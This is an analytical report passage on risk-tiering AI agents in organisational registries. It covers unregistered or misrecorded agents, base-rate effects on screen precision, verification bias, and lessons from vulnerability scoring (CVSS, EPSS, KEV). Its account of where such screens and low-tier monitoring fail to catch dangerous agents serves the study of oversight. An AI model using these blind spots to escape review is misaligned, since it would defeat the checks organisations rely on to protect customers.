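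The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

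In November 2022, the tax agency began work on a system to spot insider threats, but it did not list the system until June 2025. Another entry covers a system first used to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use it to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. GAO thought these uses needed separate entries, partly so that someone would check whether each was high-impact. Agency officials disagreed because the uses have a similar goal.

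GAO found at least one flaw in 62 of the inventory's entries. Many of these flaws, such as a missing statement of benefits, would not affect a risk tier. The more worrying problem is that the agency suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, and then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. This repeats the shadow-adoption argument and is reasonable, but nobody can compute a risk tier from those three fields.

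No outsider has audited a random sample of the whole inventory, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, and several are disputes about a definition. But they show that self-classification goes wrong even when the law requires the record, the public can read it and auditors check it. A company's internal registry usually has weaker checks.

### How the losses multiply

A dangerous agent gets close scrutiny only if it is registered, its record is correct and the screen flags it. Suppose that 80% of dangerous agents are registered, that 85% of those have correct records, and that the screen flags 90% of those. Recall, the share of all dangerous agents that reach the high tier, is then

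0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612, or 61%.

Out of 100 dangerous agents, 20 have no record, 12 have a wrong one, and the screen misses about 7 of the remaining 68. Each of the three failure rates is no more than 20%, but together they leave 39 agents undetected. If a tenth of the correct records are also out of date, recall falls from 61% to 55%.

The calculation assumes that an agent with a wrong record never reaches the high tier. This is slightly pessimistic, because the error may be in a field that doesn't affect the tier, or another field may be enough to flag the agent. If half of the agents with wrong records were flagged anyway, recall would be 67%. The rates are invented, and none of the surveys measures them.

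With these rates, improving the scoring rule helps least:

| What the organisation fixes | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| The screen flags every dangerous agent with a correct record | 68% |
| Every record is correct | 72% |
| Every agent is registered | 77% |
| Every agent is registered and every record is correct | 90% |

An organisation with an imperfect registry should therefore probably spend its next month looking for unregistered agents rather than debating whether to average or multiply the scores.

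Software can do much of the work of detecting missing, mistaken and outdated records. Discovery tools can search networks, login systems and subscription software for agents that nobody declared. A nightly scan of agents' actual permissions and connectors catches most outdated records and most false declarations. Scanners can also inspect the contents of files instead of relying on their labels. Contracted AI is harder to find because it runs on somebody else's computers. A tax agency official who tried searching contracts for keywords thought the method feasible, but GAO notes that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. In such cases the organisation has to ask the supplier.

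An agent's purpose is harder to scan for than its access. The federal label depends on whether an official treats a fraud flag as one hint among many or as the decision itself, and no permission setting shows that.

Better records also cannot raise recall above the share of dangerous agents that the recorded features can identify. The 90% in the example applies only if danger nearly always shows up in data sensitivity, external reach or permitted actions. If only 30% of dangerous agents stand out on those features, recall starts at 20%, and perfect discovery and scanning raise it only to 30%. The other 70% would then be recorded correctly in the registry but placed in the low tier.

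## What rare danger does to any screen

Most of the agents a screen flags will be harmless, even when its records are complete and correct, because very few agents are dangerous. Psychologists described this problem in the 1950s, and it affects any test for something rare.

### An example with 100,000 agents

An organisation runs 100,000 agents and has time to review 2,000 of them. Fifty of the 100,000 will cause serious harm unless somebody intervenes. That share, 0.05%, is the base rate.

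For 30 of the 50, the danger shows in the recorded features, such as access to regulated data combined with permission to email outsiders. The screen puts 90% of these, or 27, in the high tier. The other 20 have unremarkable records, so the screen flags them at the same 2% rate as agents in general. That adds 0.4 of an agent on average, which the table leaves out.

| | Will cause serious harm | Harmless | Total |
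|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 27 | 1,973 | 2,000 |
| Low tier | 23 | 97,977 | 98,000 |
| All agents | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Recall is 27 out of 50, or 54%. Precision is the share of high-tier agents that are dangerous, 27 out of 2,000, or 1.35%.

The screen in the example is quite useful despite its low precision. Reviewers who picked 2,000 agents at random would expect to find one dangerous agent instead of 27. Even a perfect screen would have a precision of only 2.5%, because the high tier has 2,000 places and there are only 50 dangerous agents to put in them.

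Nobody has measured the base rate for agents, so the 50 is a guess, and so is the split between 30 and 20. Precision depends heavily on the number of dangerous agents. It would be about 14% with 500 of them, split in the same proportions, and about 0.14% with five. Recall depends on the split, and would be 81% if the danger showed in the records of 45 of the 50.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged agent is dangerous. In words, it is the share of all agents that are both dangerous and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. With D for dangerous, F for flagged and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is

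P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D | F) is precision, P(F | D) is recall and P(D) is the base rate. P(F | not D) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless agents that the screen flags, which is 1,973 out of 99,950, or 1.974%. The example then gives

(0.54 × 0.0005) / (0.54 × 0.0005 + 0.01974 × 0.9995) = 0.00027 / 0.02 = 0.0135.

Before screening, the odds that an agent is dangerous are about 1 to 2,000. A dangerous agent is about 27 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (54% against 1.974%), so a flag multiplies the odds by about 27. That raises them only to about 1 to 73 because they started so low.

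Vrieze's lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (2016) compare the results of one medical test in two clinics. The test detects 87.5% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of being ill. In a clinic where 25% have it, the chance is 74%.

### Reading a flag as probable guilt

A common error is to treat a flagged agent as probably dangerous. A manager who hears that the screen flags 54% of dangerous agents may assume that about 54% of flagged agents are dangerous, when the true figure is 1.35%. The classic account is Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that other psychologists tended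 to confuse these two probabilities when interpreting diagnostic signs.

Experts still neglect base rates. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of a mammogram problem that physicians often get wrong. The base rate of breast cancer is 1%, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some extent when answering similar problems.

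Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day, or about 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When the target is this rare, the share of alarms that are genuine depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

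Axelsson also worried about the person who answers the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. Agent reviewers face much worse odds, with 73 harmless agents in the high tier for each dangerous one. A reviewer who examines 100 high-tier agents has about a one in four chance of finding no dangerous ones. At four hours a review, a full-time reviewer would come across about six dangerous agents a year and could easily start skimming.

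As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. For agents, the sensible middle course is to treat a flag only as a reason to look.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same arithmetic to people. Its example has 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail it, and 1,598 of them are loyal. The report also calculates that when a test of the same accuracy is given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. Good results in criminal investigations are therefore no reason to expect good results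 from screening a workforce.

### Reading a quiet low tier as proof

The opposite error is to conclude from the low tier's tiny rate of harm that the screen missed very little. In the example, 99.98% of low-tier agents are harmless, but so are 99.95% of all agents. A screen that picked agents at random would find one of the 50 dangerous agents and leave 49 in the low tier, which would still be 99.95% harmless. Finding 27 dangerous agents instead of one therefore raises the low tier's harmless share by only about 0.03 percentage points.

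When intrusions are rare, a high probability that an event with no alarm is innocent doesn't show that the detector works. Axelsson calculated this probability and saw no cause for concern because it is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. It would be 99.998% even for an unplugged detector, which never raises an alarm.

A polygraph screen can have a high accuracy rate and still miss most spies. If examiners set the threshold so that few loyal employees fail, only 41 of the 10,000 employees fail, and two of those are spies. The test then classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that a person who passes is "cleared". It warned that a pass adds little to what people already know, that very few employees are spies, and that false confidence could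 lead agencies to relax their other precautions. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without specific cause.

Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test should produce more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. Vrieze illustrates this with a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. In a group where 16% of people are true cases, the scale classifies 74% of people correctly at one cut-off, but calling nobody a case would be correct for 84%. The agent screen also fails this standard, because it classifies 98.0% of agents correctly, while calling every agent harmless would be correct for about 99.95%.

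That manager would also find none of the 50 dangerous agents. Counting correct decisions makes sense only if a needless review is as bad as a missed disaster, and with agents the missed disaster is clearly worse.

An organisation deciding whether to review a particular low-tier agent should use the low tier's rate of one dangerous agent in about 4,300. This follows the reasoning of *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), which argues that doctors deciding about a patient need the probability of illness given the test result, and that a test's detection rate does not inform that decision. But to know how much danger remains after screening, the organisation needs the number of dangerous agents left, which is 23.

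### Harm turns up where people look

In practice the organisation cannot calculate recall from the table, because it does not know that there are 50 dangerous agents. It knows only about the ones somebody has caught, and people catch more in the high tier, where they run more tests and read more logs.

Suppose the organisation detects 90% of the dangerous agents in the high tier and 20% of those in the low tier. It will know about 24.3 of the first group and 4.6 of the second, on average. Its apparent recall is then

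24.3 / (24.3 + 4.6) = 84%.

True recall is still 54%. The organisation has also underestimated the problem, since it knows of only 29 of the 50 dangerous agents.

The distortion arises because the detection rate differs between the two tiers. If the organisation detected 20% of the harm in each tier, it would know about ten dangerous agents, but its estimate of recall would be right on average. If it never detected harm in the low tier, its apparent recall would be 100%, however poor the screen. So even if nearly every agent known to have caused harm was already in the high tier, that is weak evidence that the screen works, unless the organisation monitors both tiers about equally closely.

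Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes (1983) warned that researchers can seriously misjudge a test if they use only patients whose diagnosis has been verified. There is often a good reason to leave other patients unverified. *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias* explains that if only an operation can settle the diagnosis, doctors will mostly operate on patients who tested positive. Organisations similarly reserve close review mostly for agents that the screen has flagged.

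The effect can be large in real data. *Verification Biases*, a worked tutorial, includes a data set with 471 confirmed diagnoses, only 44 of them for patients who had tested negative. Based only on these diagnoses, the test appears to detect 97.5% of sick patients.

Begg and Greenes's correction estimates the rate of danger separately in each tier and then scales it up to the size of the tier. For agents,

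recall = (N_H × d_H) / (N_H × d_H + N_L × d_L)

where N_H and N_L are the numbers of agents in the high and low tiers, and d_H and d_L are the shares of reviewed agents in each tier that prove dangerous. The organisation needs the two tier sizes, the number of agents it reviewed in each tier, and the number of those it found to be dangerous.

Suppose reviewers examine all 2,000 high-tier agents and 10,000 random low-tier agents, and find 27 dangerous agents in the high tier and two in the low-tier sample. Counting only the agents they found gives a recall of 27 out of 29, or 93%. The correction scales the two up to 19.6 for the whole low tier, so the estimated recall is 27 / 46.6, or 58%, which is much nearer the truth. Finding one more dangerous agent in the low-tier sample would have lowered the estimate to 48%, so even 10,000 random reviews give only a rough answer. At four hours each,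 those reviews would take 22 person-years.

The correction works only if, within each tier, an agent's chance of being reviewed does not depend on whether it is dangerous, which random selection ensures. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that the predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not when doctors also use other information about the patient. Reviews that follow complaints or strange log entries break this condition. They probably pick out the more dangerous low-tier agents, so extrapolating from their results would exaggerate the danger in the whole tier.

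Corrected recall also depends on whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous agent. Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues, in *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias*, note that ignoring errors in the confirming check typically makes a test look worse than it is. With agents, ignoring those errors could easily make the screen look better than it is. If reviewers mainly reread the permissions the screen has already scored, they will miss the same agents the screen missed. Suppose they recognise 90% of the dangerous agents they examine in the high tier but only half of those in the low tier. The corrected recall would then be 68%, even with random selection and a very large sample.

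### When 1% precision is good enough

A low-precision screen can still be well worth using if a false alarm does little harm and a miss does a lot. Failing a polygraph can stall a loyal employee's career, and the National Research Council found no better follow-up test to settle the matter. It contrasts this with medicine, where an imprecise screening test usually leads to a more accurate one, and it accepts that a threshold that flags more people makes sense when false positives do little harm. Screening agents is much more like mammography than like the polygraph in this respect, because a harmless agent in the high tier takes up a few hours of a reviewer's time.

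Vrieze uses psychiatric patients with a 1% risk of suicide to show how far the decision to admit depends on the loss assigned to each error. If an unnecessary hospital stay counts as a loss of 100 units and a death as 225, the expected loss is 99 units with admission and 2.25 without it, so the calculation favours sending the patient home. If the losses are 1 and 1,000, the expected loss is 0.99 with admission and 10 without it, so the calculation favours admission. The values are invented, and Vrieze asks students who should set them, which is also a fair question to put to a company whose agents could harm its customers.

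For agents, a review pays for itself on average if

p × e × H > c

where p is the probability that the agent is dangerous, e is the share of the harm that a review prevents, H is the harm a dangerous agent would do, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a four-hour review costs $400 and prevents half the harm. In the high tier, where p is 1.35%, the break-even harm is

$400 / (0.0135 × 0.5) = about $59,000.

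Reviewing the whole high tier costs $800,000 and prevents the equivalent of 13.5 serious incidents. If a serious incident costs $1 million, the organisation gets back nearly 17 times what it spends. The screen matters a great deal here, because the same reviews would be much harder to justify without it:

| Agents that reviewers examine | Share that is dangerous | Break-even harm per dangerous agent |
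|---|---|---|
| High tier | 1 in 74 | $59,000 |
| Random choice from all agents | 1 in 2,000 | $1.6 million |
| Low tier | 1 in 4,261 | $3.4 million |

The calculation looks much worse if the organisation treats every flag as proof that an agent is dangerous and switches off all 2,000 high-tier agents. If each agent's work is worth $5,000 a year, the organisation loses $10 million of useful work a year to stop 27 dangerous agents, or about $370,000 for each one.

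The average precision is also a poor guide to where to put the cut-off. An agent that barely makes the high tier is probably less dangerous than one at the top. If only one in 1,000 agents near the cut-off is dangerous, the break-even harm there is $800,000, compared with $59,000 for the whole tier. An organisation should add reviewers until examining the last agent is only just worth the cost.

The table also implies that the organisation should review every agent if a dangerous one does more than $3.4 million of harm on average, but this assumes that a review prevents as much harm in the low tier as in the high tier, which is doubtful. About 20 of the 23 dangerous agents in the low tier have records that show nothing wrong. If a review prevents only a tenth of the harm they would do, the break-even rises to about $17 million. If reviewers look only at what is already in the record, they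 will prevent almost none of it, and the reviews would be hard to justify even if the potential harm were very large.

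## What vulnerability prioritization has taught

The base rates for agents are guesses, but computer security has a similar screening problem with data on outcomes. Security teams know of far more software flaws than they can fix promptly, and attackers use only a small share of them. Teams have ranked flaws by their recorded features for about two decades, and researchers can compare those rankings with the attacks that followed.

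A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and exploiting it means using it in an attack. A published vulnerability normally has a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that different organizations know they are discussing the same flaw.

### The four instruments

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly it would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score doesn't estimate whether anyone will attack.

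The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs, including the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, mentions online and any published code for exploiting it. The model recalculates every score daily.

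The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has kept it since November 2021. It records outcomes, though incompletely. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that it has only 1,513 entries and that staff update it by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using at a weekend may wait two or three days to be added.

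Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the analyst assesses whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, ranging from "Track" (fix it on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre that helped develop SSVC, says that SSVC grew out of its own criticism of CVSS and that both SSVC and EPSS date from 2019.

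Federal agencies must now use a version of this approach. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June sets patching deadlines from four yes-or-no answers: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain total control. According to Tenable, a security vendor, the 16 possible combinations lead to five deadlines. The shortest is three days, and the agency must also check for a break-in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Even the lowest class therefore has a deadline for fixing the flaw, which most low tiers for agents lack.

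The directive also depends on records that are often missing. Tenable says CISA's answers to three of the questions are available for every CVE, but VulnCheck, another vendor, puts the coverage at 45.8%, which leaves agencies to work out the rest themselves.

### How few flaws attackers use

On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published since January, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). All of 2025 had about 48,000. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 entries for 2026 in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws.

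The percentage is only approximate because attackers may first use a flaw years after its publication, so the flaws exploited in one year can include some published earlier. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately never divides the number exploited by the number published, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total without any change in attacks.

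The share also depends on what counts as exploitation. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, cites evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, many times the number in KEV. That would be nearly 4% of the CVEs published by June 2026. By any of these counts, attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but picking them out is still much easier than the task in the agent example, where the base rate was 0.05%.

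### Severity is a weak guide to attacks

Allodi and Massacci tested whether a high CVSS score predicts exploitation. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), the preprint of their 2014 article, borrows its design from medicine, where doctors can compare smoking rates among patients with and without lung cancer. In place of the cancer patients, the study used vulnerabilities that the security firm Symantec had seen in real attacks. The comparison groups came from a public archive of exploit code, the exploit kits that criminals sell to each other, and the US National Vulnerability Database. Allodi and Massacci controlled for software, year and type of impact, and repeated the random sampling 400 times for each comparison.

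A 2014 study concluded that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. The presence of an exploit on the black market was a much better reason to fix one. This was a hard test for CVSS because the study controlled for impact, which is part of the score, and that probably removed some of the score's predictive value.

CVSS does better in more recent figures. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found evidence of attacks on 626 of 54,012 vulnerabilities with scores of 9.0 or higher (1.2%), compared with 1,733 of all 400,837 vulnerabilities in the data set (0.43%). A critical flaw was therefore about 2.7 times as likely as the average flaw to have been used in an attack. This ratio may overstate how well CVSS predicts attacks, because Heaton used current scores, and analysts tend to raise a score after an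 attack. Heaton also found that 188 of the exploited flaws, about one in nine, scored below 7.0, so a team that fixed only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have missed them.

### What EPSS gained by learning from attacks

CVSS uses a formula that experts wrote. EPSS instead uses a model trained on records of which flaws attackers had used. Its developers report a large improvement in their own tests, where recall is called "coverage" and precision is called "efficiency".

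In Jacobs and colleagues' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), fixing all 2,773 flaws that CVSS scored at 7 or above caught 62.7% of the exploited ones. Prioritizing by EPSS caught the same share with 1,091 fixes. The advantage was proportionally larger at the top of the CVSS scale, where fixing 61 flaws chosen by EPSS caught as many exploited ones as fixing all 432 that CVSS scored at 10.

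Jacobs and colleagues' *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared later versions:

| Which flaws the team fixes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or above | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2 score of 0.037 or above | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, at a comparable setting | 90.4% | 24.1% |

By these figures, the third rule selects about a third fewer vulnerabilities than the CVSS rule but catches nearly three times as many of the exploited ones. In another comparison, a CVSS cut-off of 7 reached 82% recall by selecting 58.1% of all published vulnerabilities, while an EPSS cut-off of 0.088 reached the same recall by selecting 7.3%.

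According to *SecScore* (2024), EPSS grew from 16 input variables in its first version to 1,477 in its third, while its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 0.299 to 0.728. These scores are only loosely comparable, because the first version predicted exploitation over a year and later ones over 30 days. For version 5, released on 15 June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing.

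The developers ran all these tests themselves, on the same kind of attack data they used for training. If their sensors rarely detect attacks on some type of software, the model learns to rate that software as safe, and the tests count that rating as correct.

### What outsiders found

Independent tests still mostly favour EPSS over CVSS, but they find much lower recall than EPSS's developers reported. Shimizu and Hashimoto's *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) used vendors' reports of exploitation as the outcome. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), that test covered 28,377 vulnerabilities, and an EPSS cut-off of 0.088 caught 48.89% of the exploited ones. The developers had reported 82% at the same cut-off, so measured recall can depend heavily on the source of the outcome data.

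Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran the test that most resembles triage by an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers. They used each vulnerability's scores from 30 days after publication to select 5% of the population by CVSS and, separately, 5% by EPSS. They left out flaws already in KEV. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to KEV in the next 180 days.

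| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random list would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in 2025, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance and CVSS two and a half times as well. But EPSS's precision was only 0.83%, and the two lists together missed more than half of the flaws in each period. The base rate was 0.10%, about twice the rate assumed for agents.

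CVSS also failed to rank the flaws near its cut-off. In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8, but there were only 1,678 places for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places with the earliest published. The luckiest choice would have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9, still well below EPSS. For early 2026, other choices would have given totals from 1 to 5, so the apparent lead of CVSS in that period means very little. One flaw that later entered KEV was left out only because it was published on 11 March, and flaws from before mid-February had already filled the list.

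A vulnerability's scores can change while the flaw stays the same. A week after CVE-2025-68613 was published in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 0.035, and both lists included it. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS list, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added it to KEV in March.

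Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic index on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from April to July 2024. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Agreement between any two systems ranged from -0.01 to 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures overstate the disagreement because the researchers sorted the scores into equal bands, which treats a probability of 0.1 like a severity of 1 out of 10, though the two were never meant to be equivalent. Their rank correlations avoid this problem and show some weak to moderate agreement. The systems also measure different things, so they would disagree even if each were perfect.

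Koscinski and colleagues' most quoted result concerns how EPSS scored flaws before they entered KEV. Of 1,226 KEV entries, only 19.9% had ever reached a score of 0.5 beforehand, and 22.4% had no score at all. Their conclusion that EPSS underperforms as a predictor seems too harsh, because 0.5 is a demanding standard when exploitation is so rare, and teams can use far lower cut-offs. They also checked scores only at the start of each month, so they would find no earlier score for a flaw that appeared on the 5th and entered KEV on the 20th. Still, the result shows that a team that waits for a score of 0.5 would miss most of the flaws that end up in KEV.

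CVSS's seemingly better result on the 13 flaws in the Microsoft sample that were in KEV is not very impressive. It scored 12 of them at 7 or higher, but it also scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high.

### Triage at the source

Many teams score vulnerabilities using data from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's analysts once aimed to add details such as severity scores and affected products to every CVE. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

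Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized three groups of software flaws for analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists them as flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets an official definition of critical. NIST still publishes the rest but labels them "lowest priority" and schedules no immediate analysis. It also moved its older backlog out of the queue. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. It invites users to request an analysis by email, but this works only if somebody already suspects a problem.

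This was probably unavoidable, but the record of a flaw that NIST puts in its low tier may now reach other organisations with blank fields, and a scheme that needs those fields cannot rank the flaw properly. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. In the tests by Martinuz and Ceravolo, submitters and other outside providers already supplied most of the scores. Without those scores, CVSS would have caught one of the 40 flaws in 2025 instead of five, and none of the 11 in early 2026.

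Flaws later added to KEV were, if anything, less likely than other flaws to have a severity assessment from NVD thirty days after publication. In the 2025 group, 15% of the later KEV entries had one, compared with 20% of the other flaws. In early 2026 the figures were 18% and 32%. With only 51 KEV entries in total, this could be chance, and most of the data predate the new policy.

### Moderate flaws that combine

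CVSS normally rates one flaw at a time, but attackers often use several in sequence, which is called an exploit chain. Suppose one flaw in a file server lets an outsider read a few temporary files, and another lets a logged-in administrator run forbidden commands. Each might get a middling score, because the first changes nothing on the server and the second requires an administrator's account. But if a temporary file contains an administrator's login token, an outsider can use both flaws to take over the server.

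The SANS Internet Storm Center similarly argues that a flaw scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs actively use in a chain is more dangerous in practice than one scored 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks. Scoring each flaw more accurately would not solve this, since both scores in the file-server example could be correct. EPSS can partly compensate because it learns from attacks, including those that chain flaws together, but only once criminals are using the chain.

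AI-driven discovery has given attackers more flaws to combine. According to KIberblick, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of this year's growth in discovered flaws. A system with 20 unfixed flaws has 190 possible pairs, and one with 40 has 780, so doubling the flaws roughly quadruples the pairs. Most pairs are useless to an attacker, but AI tools probably also make it easier to look for the useful ones.

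The same flood has pushed software maintainers towards sorting by severity. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project, which maintains a very widely used data-transfer tool, has accepted reports of low and medium flaws only as public posts, while still handling high and critical ones privately. More than 90% of recent reports were rated below high. The maintainers have good reasons, since more people can help with a public report. But an attacker who already has half of an exploit chain can now read about a possible second half before anyone has fixed it.

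There is little sign so far that individual AI-found flaws are unusually dangerous. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) by mid-2026, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures count flaws individually, so they cannot show whether chains of flaws have become more common.

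### Scores that arrive after the attack

Scores that analysts calculate after a flaw is published also cannot prevent attacks that have already begun. VulnCheck found that 23.43% of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication.

KEV listings are also concentrated soon after a flaw is published. In the 2025 data of Martinuz and Ceravolo, CISA had listed 92 flaws by day 30 and added another 40 in the next 180 days. A team that waited a month for better information would therefore have set its priorities after 70% of the listings had been made. It could still have found those 92 in the catalogue, and EPSS caught 16 of the later 40, so it would have identified 108 of the 132. But many of the 92 were listed after attackers had already used them against someone else.

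EPSS has a related weakness, because the published exploit code and online discussion it relies on tend to appear around the time attacks begin or afterwards. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies in which EPSS scores were often low or missing when serious flaws entered KEV.

AI seems to have shortened the time available, although the figures conflict. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet Pogorelec (2026) reports on third-quarter data from the security firm Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The two companies cannot be measuring the same group of flaws, because if 71% of attacks started within a week, the median would be less than a week. Not all the trends point towards faster attacks. The share of flaws exploited by publication day was down from 28.93% in 2025, and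 the number exploited within a month held steady at roughly 200 per half-year while the number published rose sharply.

AI has also made the warning signs less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes fake AI-written exploits as common for high-profile flaws. Many other public repositories contain a polished description but no exploit code. A model that treats published code as a sign of danger will raise the wrong scores unless it can tell working code from fakes. EPSS's developers say they improved this part of the system for version 5.

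### What carries over to agents

The difficulty of finding rare cases applies to agents too. Even with a national catalogue of attacks and a model that specialists have improved for years, fewer than one in 100 of the flaws that EPSS selected in the fixed-budget test later entered KEV. An organisation should expect similar or worse precision from an agent screen.

The clearest warning is that security teams have long treated severity as a measure of likelihood. Data sensitivity and external reach resemble the impact and access questions in CVSS, and like CVSS scores, they may be only weakly related to whether an incident happens. A scheme that ranks agents on these features alone will probably repeat this mistake and, like CVSS, produce many ties. An organisation that has to choose 2,000 agents from 20,000 in the top tier of a three-tier scheme cannot use the tiers to do so, and will mostly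 end up choosing by an arbitrary rule such as registration date unless it picks a better one.

The most encouraging result in this literature is the gain from training on outcomes, which should also carry over to agent triage. Replacing an expert formula with a model trained on attack data cut the work needed for the same recall by more than half in the first EPSS paper, and by about seven-eighths in the third version. No published agent scheme described here adjusts its weights in response to incidents.

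However, EPSS depends on three things that do not yet exist for agents. One is a shared catalogue of outcomes. If a company's agent leaks a customer list, the company may fix the agent without reporting the leak, and then nobody else learns which features the agent had. A single organisation has too few cases to learn much from. The organisation in the earlier example knew of 29 dangerous agents, which might be enough to estimate the effect of one or two features but not of the 1,477 in EPSS.

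Agents also lack common identifiers. A CVE number refers to the same flaw in every copy of a program, so an attack on one user is evidence of risk to every other user. Agents at two companies may both be called "invoice helper" and have nothing else in common.

An agent can also change within months, so an outcome from March may be poor evidence about the same agent in June. A software flaw stays the same until somebody changes the code, even if its scores change.

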